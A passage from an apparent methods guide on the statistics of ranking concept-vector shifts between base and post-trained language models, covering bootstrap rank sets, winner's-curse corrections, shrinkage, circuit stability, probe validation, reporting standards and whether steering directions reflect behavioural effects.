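The bootstrap treats the measured shifts as the true ones. When many true shifts are equal or nearly equal, the measured shifts are more spread out than the true ones, so the redrawn lists preserve an order that arose by chance.

Suppose again that none of the 171 concepts has shifted and that all errors are independent, so the top estimate is about 2.7 standard errors above zero. Each bootstrap repetition adds new noise to this estimate, but the concept would still appear in the top ten about two-thirds of the time. In a new study, its chance of reaching the top ten would be 10 in 171, or 6%.

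Mogstad and colleagues prove that rank intervals from this kind of bootstrap can cover the true rank less often than intended whenever there are more than two items. If all the items are tied, the coverage falls towards zero as their number grows. The OECD has used such a bootstrap to report ranges of ranks for countries in its PISA school tests.

It is therefore better to use the bootstrap to estimate the errors of the differences, and to build rank sets from those. In each repetition, the researcher takes the difference between the redrawn shifts for each pair of concepts, subtracts the difference in the original data, and divides by its standard error. The researcher records the largest absolute value over all pairs, and the 95th percentile of these maxima across repetitions replaces the Bonferroni threshold. This method remains valid when shifts are tied. The share of repetitions in which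 a concept stays in the top ten still usefully describes the list, but it is not the probability that the concept belongs there.

### What the winner's curse distorts

Rank sets do not correct the size of the top measured shift, which is usually too large. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two ways to measure this overstatement, comparing the estimate with either the chosen concept's own true shift or the largest true shift in the list. Suppose brooding has the top measured shift, 0.040, but its true shift is 0.035, and gloomy has the largest true shift, 0.037. The estimate is 0.005 above brooding's true shift and 0.003 above gloomy's. The difference between these two overstatements, 0.002, is the regret, which is how much smaller the true shift is because the researcher picked brooding instead of gloomy.

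The first measure matters most for a published ranking, because readers will take the reported shift as a fact about brooding. Regret matters more when the list is only used to select concepts for further experiments. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, picking the highest uncorrected estimate gave the lowest regret, so a correction can make the estimated shift more accurate without leading to a better choice of concept.

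### Splitting the sample or widening the interval

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, in which the researcher picks the top concepts with one half of the data and measures their shifts with the other. Because the second half had no influence on the choice, ordinary estimates and intervals are valid, assuming only that the halves are independent. But with half the data, each standard error grows by about 40%, and the researcher is more likely to pick the wrong concepts. Cross-fitting repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two results. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting removed bias best when the true effects were equal or similar, and that the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart.

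For a concept ranking, the halves must contain different pairs as well as different prompts, because new prompts do not remove direction error. If a language model writes the pairs, the researcher can rank with all the data instead of halving it, then generate new pairs and prompts for only the top ten concepts. For 171 concepts, this adds about 6% more pairs.

Simultaneous intervals use all the data and remain valid for any method of selection. With 171 concepts, the Bonferroni interval extends 3.6 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 2. Part of this extra width is wasted because the interval is centred on an estimate that is probably too high. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, using simulations where every true mean was zero and the selection involved some added noise. Even the narrowest valid interval centred on the winner's estimate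 was wider on average than an interval from data fission, which uses a noisy version of the data for selection and the remaining information for estimation.

### Conditional and hybrid intervals

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects for this selection. The winning concept's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's, so if the errors are independent and normal, it follows a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's value. Its conditional interval contains every true shift for which the observed estimate would not be unusual under this cut-off distribution. The interval is valid for the particular concept that won, but it requires normally distributed errors with a known or well-estimated covariance.

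It can also become extremely wide. The table shows 95% intervals for the top-ranked concept in a list of 171 when its estimate is 4 standard errors above zero. The uncorrected interval would be 2.0 to 6.0 standard errors, and the simultaneous interval would be 0.4 to 7.6.

| Runner-up's estimate | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.0 |
| 3.0 | 0.1 to 5.9 | 0.2 to 6.0 |
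| 3.9 | −33 to 5.0 | −0.2 to 5.1 |

When the runner-up is close behind, we would expect even a winner with a low true shift to have an estimate just above the cut-off, so the data can hardly rule out low values. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows the same problem in a simpler form. Its conditional test rejects the null hypothesis only if the smallest p-value is less than the significance level times the second smallest. If the two smallest p-values are 0.0001 and 0.0004, the winner is not significant at the 0.05 level, because its p-value would have to be below 0.00002.

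The hybrid interval, also from Andrews and colleagues, prevents these extreme cases. It uses a small part of the permitted error (a tenth in the table) for a simultaneous interval, then computes a conditional interval that must lie within it. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the concepts that might have ranked first.

Mogstad and colleagues applied both methods to real rankings. For the top commuting zone among all 741, the conditional interval for its mobility was −2.70 to 0.66, although the measure cannot be negative. In the Seattle data, they compared average mobility in the top third of areas with that in the rest. The conditional interval for the difference was −0.030 to 0.091 and the hybrid interval was 0.034 to 0.091, so only the hybrid method showed a clear advantage for the top third. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the hybrid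 intervals were stable but too wide.

Concept rankings are a difficult case for conditional intervals because lists of emotions contain many near-synonyms with similar shifts. Near-synonyms also have correlated errors, which change the cut-off, so the calculation needs the full covariance matrix.

### Newer corrections

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the zoom correction, which adjusts mainly for concepts close enough to the winner to have plausibly won. Its simplest form starts with a Bonferroni interval for the whole list and drops the concept furthest behind if its gap to the winner is more than four times the interval's half-width. Dropping a concept uses up a little of the permitted error and narrows the interval for the remaining concepts. The method needs a bound on each estimate's error but no assumption about how the errors are correlated.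 It also has versions for the top $k$ concepts and for probes with unequal errors.

With Claude's list, at the precision estimated earlier, the method would make the interval only about 1% narrower. The half-width is 3.6 standard errors, so the method drops a concept only if it is more than 14 standard errors behind brooding, and the whole list spans only about 20. If the standard errors were a quarter as large and the shifts stayed the same, the gap between brooding and gloomy would be about 11 standard errors. The lower half-width would then be about 2.0 standard errors, almost the same as without a correction.

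Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a little randomness to the selection. Sets of concepts with higher total estimates are more likely to be selected, but the highest set is not certain to be. This avoids the sharp cut-off that makes conditional intervals so wide, and the researcher decides in advance how much selection quality to give up. In a simulation with normal data, the method selected almost as well as a plain top-$k$ rule, and its intervals reached the intended coverage for the selected concepts. The standard conditional intervals were 496% longer. Zoom intervals were also longer, and they covered the true value too rarely when a particular candidate had won, though they are not designed to guarantee coverage in each such case. The drawback for a published ranking is that another random seed could produce a different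 top ten from the same data.

When only p-values are available, a reader can use the method in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (Perry and Witten, 2026), which splits each p-value into one part for selection and another for testing. In the symmetric version, both parts start as the square root of the p-value, and a coin flip determines which one to multiply by a random number between 0 and 1. If the concept has not shifted, the two parts are independent, so selecting on the first does not bias the second.

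The square roots of the p-values 0.0001 and 0.0004 are 0.01 and 0.02, so whichever of the two concepts the randomised selection puts first is significant at 0.05, however close the other one is. But the random numbers can also put a concept with much weaker evidence first. The simplest version of the method requires independent p-values, which concept probes rarely produce, though Perry and Witten extend it to dependent ones.

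None of these methods corrects a standard error that leaves out the error in the directions. New pairs for the top few concepts are usually the better choice when they are easy to write, because they test the direction and the shift together. The other corrections are most useful for published data or for texts that are hard to replace.

### Shrinkage

The corrections so far adjust the top shift or its interval. Shrinkage adjusts every estimate and can change the order of the list. If the true shifts are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, and concept $k$ has a measured shift $s_k$ with standard error $\sigma_k$, the best estimate of its true shift is

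$$\bar s+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_k^2}\,(s_k-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean shift of the group. The fraction is the share of the variance among such estimates that comes from true differences.

Suppose the true shifts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate from a probe with a standard error of 2 is multiplied by 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so an estimate of 3 shrinks to 0.6. With a standard error of 0.5, the multiplier is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so an estimate of 2 shrinks to 1.6. The concept with the smaller measured shift now ranks higher, but the concept with the noisier probe still has about a 16% chance of having the larger true shift.

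If the normal model is right, shrinkage also removes the winner's curse on average. The formula already corrects for the upward errors that high estimates tend to contain, so the top concept's estimate needs no further correction for having been picked as the highest.

The researcher can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured shifts. In Claude's list, noise from the prompts makes up about 5% of the variance, so the shift for brooding shrinks only from 0.040 to 0.038. The order stays the same because this calculation gives every emotion the same standard error. Mogstad and colleagues, discussing neighbourhood data, point out that a particular estimate can be imprecise even when the average noise is low. A few emotions with weak probes could need much more shrinkage than brooding, but the published list does not show which ones.

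Shifts along unit-length directions need a different shrinkage fraction, because an inaccurate direction has already reduced the true part of the shift. If stray readings vary as much as true shifts do, the right fraction is the direction's accuracy. With 100 pairs, this is 0.88 for the strong concept and 0.41 for the weak one. Subtracting the noise variance and applying the usual formula would give 0.17 for the weak concept, which shrinks its shift twice for the same error.

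Shrinkage gives poor estimates when a few concepts have very large shifts and the rest have none. Suppose two of the 171 concepts rose by 6.5, two fell by 6.5 and the others did not move. The standard deviation of the true shifts is again about 1, so the formula gives the same fractions as before. With an error of 2, it shrinks an estimate of 6.5 to 1.3. Given the true pattern, the best guess is about 4.6, because noise alone rarely produces such a large value. The formula shrinks an estimate of 3 to 0.6, but the best guess is about 0.05. Rankings of learned features may follow this pattern, since a small fraction of features can account for most of the total shift. A model that allows for many zeros and a few large values suits them better than a normal distribution.

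Wrong standard errors are a more common danger in concept rankings. If the noisy probe's error is really 2 but the reported standard error is 0.5 because it leaves out uncertainty in the probe's direction, the estimate of 3 shrinks only to 2.4. The noisy probe still ranks above the precise probe, at 1.6, even though the list looks corrected.

The value towards which the estimates shrink also matters. A researcher might shrink each emotion's estimate towards the mean of its family, such as hostile anger, instead of the mean of the whole list. This helps if the family's true shifts are similar. But if a probe is very noisy, the result is mostly the family mean and contains little information about the emotion itself. Mogstad and colleagues describe a similar case, in which economists combined noisy estimates from families who moved with more precise ones from families who stayed. In most commuting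 zones, the combined forecast gave at least 90% of the weight to the estimates from families who stayed, so a ranking of the forecasts would mostly repeat the ranking of those estimates.

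## Designing and reporting a concept ranking

Interpretability researchers have few shared rules for designing or reporting studies like these. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) notes that the field has no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments and cites two peer-reviewed studies that proposed competing explanations for the same mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, criticises work that reports results on carefully selected examples or on tasks where a method does well. Circuit discovery, a different branch of interpretability with a similar statistical structure, has produced some of the most detailed measurements of how much results depend on the data and the analysis.

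### Lessons from circuit discovery

A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that supposedly carries out one task. To find one, researchers estimate how much each connection affects the output on each example, average these estimates across examples, and keep the connections with the highest averages. A top-ten list of concepts is also made by applying a cut-off to many noisy averages.

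*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search, using three small language models and three tasks, such as making a verb agree with its noun. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across examples was typically about half the mean. With the fast approximation that researchers commonly use instead, it often exceeded the mean.

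They then reran the whole search on changed data, including 100 bootstrap samples. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical circuits.

| What changed | Mean overlap between circuits |
|---|---|
| Examples redrawn with replacement | 0.56 |
| Newly generated examples | 0.79 |
| Wording of the prompts | 0.80 |

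Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is more stable under a change of prompts than individual connections are under sampling noise. But newly generated examples also contain sampling noise, at least as much as a redrawn set of the same size, so the gap between the first two rows may have another cause.

Some analysis settings mattered even more. In one model and task, changing two settings together produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.09. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers justify and vary their settings, vary the strength of the intervention, and report the mean overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

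In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven analysis choices together on a single task, again using GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the computation and how many components take part. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time, and of the two most common statements, one placed the computation in early layers and the other in late layers. Holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered the disagreement to 59%, while holding the random seed fixed barely changed it. The seed determined which prompts entered the analysis, so a researcher who redrew only the prompts would have missed nearly all of this instability.

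The advice to redraw the data and vary the settings applies directly to concept rankings, but the 0.8 threshold does not. It would require two top-ten lists to share about nine concepts. If a list of 171 concepts has a reliability of 0.95, the rough estimate for Claude's emotions when only prompt noise counts, two independent repetitions would share seven or eight of their top ten. That is an overlap of about 0.6, even though their shifts would correlate at 0.95. The overlap is low because concepts just above and below the cut-off have nearly equal shifts. The correlation between repeated lists describes a ranking's stability better, because a ranking can include every concept and doesn't need the cut-off that a circuit does.

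### Checks on the concept vectors

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) recommends computing concept vectors at several layers of an image model, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting which parts of the image a vector depends on.

The first recommendation comes from cases where different layers gave contradictory results. In a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, vectors for shapes classified more than 93% of test images correctly at every layer. Yet the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Layers disagreed completely for only 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in the synthetic data and 2.1% in photographs.

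To show why related concepts matter, Nicolson and colleagues trained a model on images in which only triangles could be red. The vector for "red" then got a high score for the class "striped triangles" because it also partly encoded "triangle". Colour is irrelevant to that class, and the model probably did not rely on colour, since it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly.

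A plausible concept ranking is weak evidence that its probes work, as their example from skin-cancer diagnosis shows. With random skin images as the contrast, vectors for clinical features such as irregular streaks reached an accuracy of only 50–65%. Using images without the feature as the contrast raised this to 60–75%, but vectors with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, became unusually similar. The researchers suspect this happened because the vectors shared the same contrast images, and they concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores. Yet many of the scores agreed across layers, and the atypical features scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect.

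Checking several layers and related concepts is just as useful for language models. For example, if the directions for calm and anxious point the same way, the neutral texts they share may be the reason. Language models have no exact counterpart to the plot of image regions, but a researcher can compare directions from early and late tokens of the same texts. The rates of disagreement do not apply to activation shifts, because TCAV counts the signs of gradients, which activation shifts do not use.

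### A plan for 200 concepts

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 200 concepts shifted most between a base model and its post-trained version. Before collecting any data, they write down the concepts, the layer, the token position, the measurement scale, the smallest shift that would matter, and how they will handle probes that fail validation. They keep a separate list of hypotheses for concepts they already expect to shift, because these need a milder correction than concepts picked from the top of the ranking.

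*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, shows one way to make such a plan checkable. The researchers committed every confirmatory metric, threshold and prediction to version control before reading the relevant data, and added later changes as dated amendments. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

The next step is a pilot with 50 pairs per concept. The agreement between the two halves of a concept's pairs gives that concept's noise ratio, which the sample-size formula converts into the number of pairs the concept needs. The table shows invented but plausible results for a target accuracy of 0.90.

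| Noise ratio | Concepts | Agreement between pilot halves | Pairs needed | Pairs with a cap of 500 | Accuracy with the cap | Accuracy with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.71 | 43 | 50 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.45 | 128 | 128 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.20 | 426 | 426 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.05 | 2,130 | 500 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

Without a cap, the 20 noisiest concepts would take 62% of all pairs. A cap of 500 pairs per concept reduces the total to about 36,000, or 179 per concept on average. Giving every concept 179 pairs would use the same total, but compared with the capped allocation, it would improve directions that are already good and worsen the weak ones.

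The pilot's noise ratios are rough for the weakest concepts, so the researcher should recompute the agreement after the main batch of pairs and report that value.

The budget also has to cover evaluation prompts, which need fewer model runs because all 200 concepts share them. Adding a prompt takes two runs, one in each condition, while adding a pair for every concept takes 400. Under the assumptions of the earlier variance example, the best ratio for a concept with $R=30$ is about 26 prompts per pair. With 128 pairs per concept, that is about 3,300 prompts, which would account for about 11% of the runs for pairs and prompts combined.

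| Prompts, with 128 pairs | Standard deviation of the shift |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0146 |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 |
| 3,300 | 0.0082 |
| Unlimited | 0.0077 |

These 3,300 prompts should be new. The researcher can use a smaller set, perhaps 500, to find bugs and compare layers, and should open the 3,300 only once the rest of the analysis is settled. Keeping some data for a later replication also helps. *Natural Ungrokking* trained models with three extra random seeds and left them unexamined for this purpose.

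Each probe then has to sort new pairs written from a different template, and its similarities with related concepts have to make sense. *Natural Ungrokking* sets a good example for handling failures by marking a prediction as unscoreable, rather than as a success or failure, when the measuring instrument failed its validity check. A probe for envy that fails either check gives no information about whether envy shifted, so the published list should show envy as unmeasured, not unchanged. The researcher might rewrite the pairs once if the plan permits it and the paper reports both attempts.

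### What dropping weak probes costs

If the 20 noisiest concepts are as likely to have shifted as the others, dropping them to make the ranking look cleaner would remove an average of one of the true top ten, with about a two-in-three chance of removing at least one.

An accuracy cutoff may also remove some kinds of concepts more than others. In the skin-cancer example, vectors for rulers and dark image corners, which have nothing to do with the disease, mostly reached 80–90% accuracy, well above the clinical features. A researcher who required 80% would have removed the medical concepts and kept the irrelevant ones. Simple visual objects are easier to detect than clinical judgements, and in text, concepts with a distinctive vocabulary are probably easier than subtle ones such as envy.

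A filter can greatly change the mix of results that remain. In Mahale's results, a threshold rule discarded 0.3% of the combinations that used one metric and 78% of those that used another, so a metric that should have made up a quarter of the results made up half. Mahale published the discard rate for each metric. The equivalent for a concept ranking is the share of probes that failed in each family of concepts. If most of the failed probes were for quiet social emotions, the remaining list could suggest that training had mainly affected loud emotions.

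Noisy probes can usually stay in the list with a wide range of ranks and a strongly shrunken estimate, so readers can see how weak the evidence is. Confounded probes are better listed separately, outside the ranking, because their intervals can be narrow even when they describe the wrong concept. If each direction is measured against the mean of all the concepts, the plan should also state whether excluded concepts still count toward that mean, because removing them slightly changes every other direction.

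### What to report

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The full ranked list with the size of every shift | It shows the gaps around the cut-off and the concepts that barely moved |
| The number of pairs for each concept and the number of prompts | Readers can judge which source of error is larger |
| Probe validation on held-out text, including failures | It separates concepts that stayed still from concepts that nobody could measure |
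| Standard errors that cover both pairs and prompts | Errors from prompts alone can make a poor direction look like a certain shift |
| The null distribution | "More than chance" has a different meaning for random directions than for control concepts |
| The number of tests, including every layer, position and prompt set tried | Readers can apply their own correction |
| The range of ranks for each concept | It shows which parts of the order the data support |
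| The ranking under another prompt format or layer | It shows how far the order depends on choices that could have gone differently |

For the last item, a researcher could combine two formats, three layers and two sets of prompts into 12 rankings, and report how many of them place each concept in the top ten. The researcher should not turn this count into a p-value. Mahale computed no p-value across the analysis settings because they form a grid that the researcher designed, not a random sample.

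Unreliability also limits how strongly two of these rankings can correlate. If each has a reliability of 0.75, they would correlate at only about 0.75 even if the true shifts were identical. A reader who doesn't know the reliabilities might take a correlation of 0.7 as a sign that the format matters.

Researchers publishing an exploratory list mostly need to report the full ranking, the failed probes and the rank ranges, which help readers choose what to test next without overlooking a concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes exploratory work from its framework for testing explanations. P-values add little as long as the researchers present the list as exploratory.

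To judge a claim that post-training raised guilt, readers most need the validation of the guilt probe, a standard error that includes uncertainty in the probe's direction, a comparison with control concepts, and results on a second set of examples in another format. These matter more than the ranks of the other 199 concepts. Readers also need to know whether the researcher named guilt in advance, and if not, it is essential to report how many tests were run.

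*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks researchers to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. A concept ranking by itself supports only a descriptive claim about how activations differ between two conditions.

### Does a reliable rank show an effect on behaviour?

A direction can detect a concept well without being a good way to change it. Suppose happy and sad texts differ on average by 1 in each of two coordinates. The first coordinate has a variance of 1, and the second has a variance of 9 because it also varies with the topic. The best linear classifier gives them weights of 1 and 1/9, because the second is less reliable. But the model may use both equally, and steering along the classifier's direction would move the second only one-ninth as far as the first.

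*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions between such a classifier and the difference of means, adjusting the steering strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the difference of means as the best directions for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This mildly supports using the difference of means, as most concept rankings do, but it also means that a direction's high detection accuracy is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

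*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers restricted classifiers for 50 concepts to the parts of activation space that most affect later computation. Steering improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares two ways of predicting the effect of removing a learned feature from a model's activations. The first uses a probe, which regresses the right answer's log-probability on the feature's reading at the final token across prompts. The second uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as the activation changes. Across four models, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of the removals that had any effect, while the probe did so in only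 17% to 35%.

The probes were right less than half the time, but much of the shortfall from chance came from counting a prediction of zero as a miss. The probe predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive at the final token, even if it is active earlier in the prompt. In three of the models, the probe predicted practically no effect for 29% to 37% of the selected features, although the gradient predicted one. Real sign reversals also occurred, but less often. The regression slope and the average gradient had opposite signs in 27 of the 141 cases where both were clearly different from zero.

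These probes predict an answer's probability and do not measure a shift between two models, so the percentages do not apply to concept rankings. The comparison of selection methods is more relevant. In every combination of model and task, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. Researchers can use the same idea to screen a concept ranking by computing the gradient of a behavioural score once per prompt, projecting it onto all 200 directions, and multiplying each result by the concept's shift. This estimates how much each shift contributes to the behaviour, but only for small changes. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most features when the steering was five times as strong as the feature's largest natural activation.

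A probe's direction can detect its concept almost perfectly and still make the model express that concept less when added to its activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such directions in the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction for wealth-seeking had an AUC of 0.97, yet adding it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less, and the effect grew steadily with the steering strength. If post-training increased activation along this direction, that increase might make the model less interested in wealth, although a reader would naturally conclude the opposite.

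Torop and colleagues found inverted directions for all five concepts in all three models they tested. They picked the three strongest for each concept in each model, so these 45 directions show that inversion happens but not how common it is. The rate may also differ for the activations that most rankings use, which sum the outputs of many heads.

The researchers could usually recognise an inverted direction without generating any text. They added the direction to one head, read the probes for the same concept in later heads, and classified the direction as inverted if those readings fell on average. This test was correct for 81% of a balanced set of 90 directions. Reversing the sign of the directions it flagged improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

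The choice of layer also matters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) trained small networks to recover the right answer from activations in Gemma 2 2B. In a middle layer, the networks succeeded on more than 70% of prompts for all five types of task, but steering there had no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, where the model's own output layer could already decode some of the answers. Across 24 families of concepts, how well the output layer could decode the answers predicted how strongly steering worked, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. All these tasks had one-word answers, so this way of predicting steering may not work for emotions. But a reliable shift in a middle layer could similarly have little effect on what the model writes.

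Ordinary steering also doesn't fully test what readers usually conclude from a ranking, which is that the shift in a concept such as guilt changed the model's behaviour. It shows that the model responds to a push along the guilt direction, often a much larger push than training gave it. To test the conclusion itself, a researcher can undo the shift by subtracting $s_k\hat v_k$ from the post-trained model's activations and check whether its behaviour moves back towards the base model's. Removing equally large components along control concepts would show whether guilt matters more than other directions. A null result would be harder to interpret because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, other pathways in a network can compensate for what a researcher removes.
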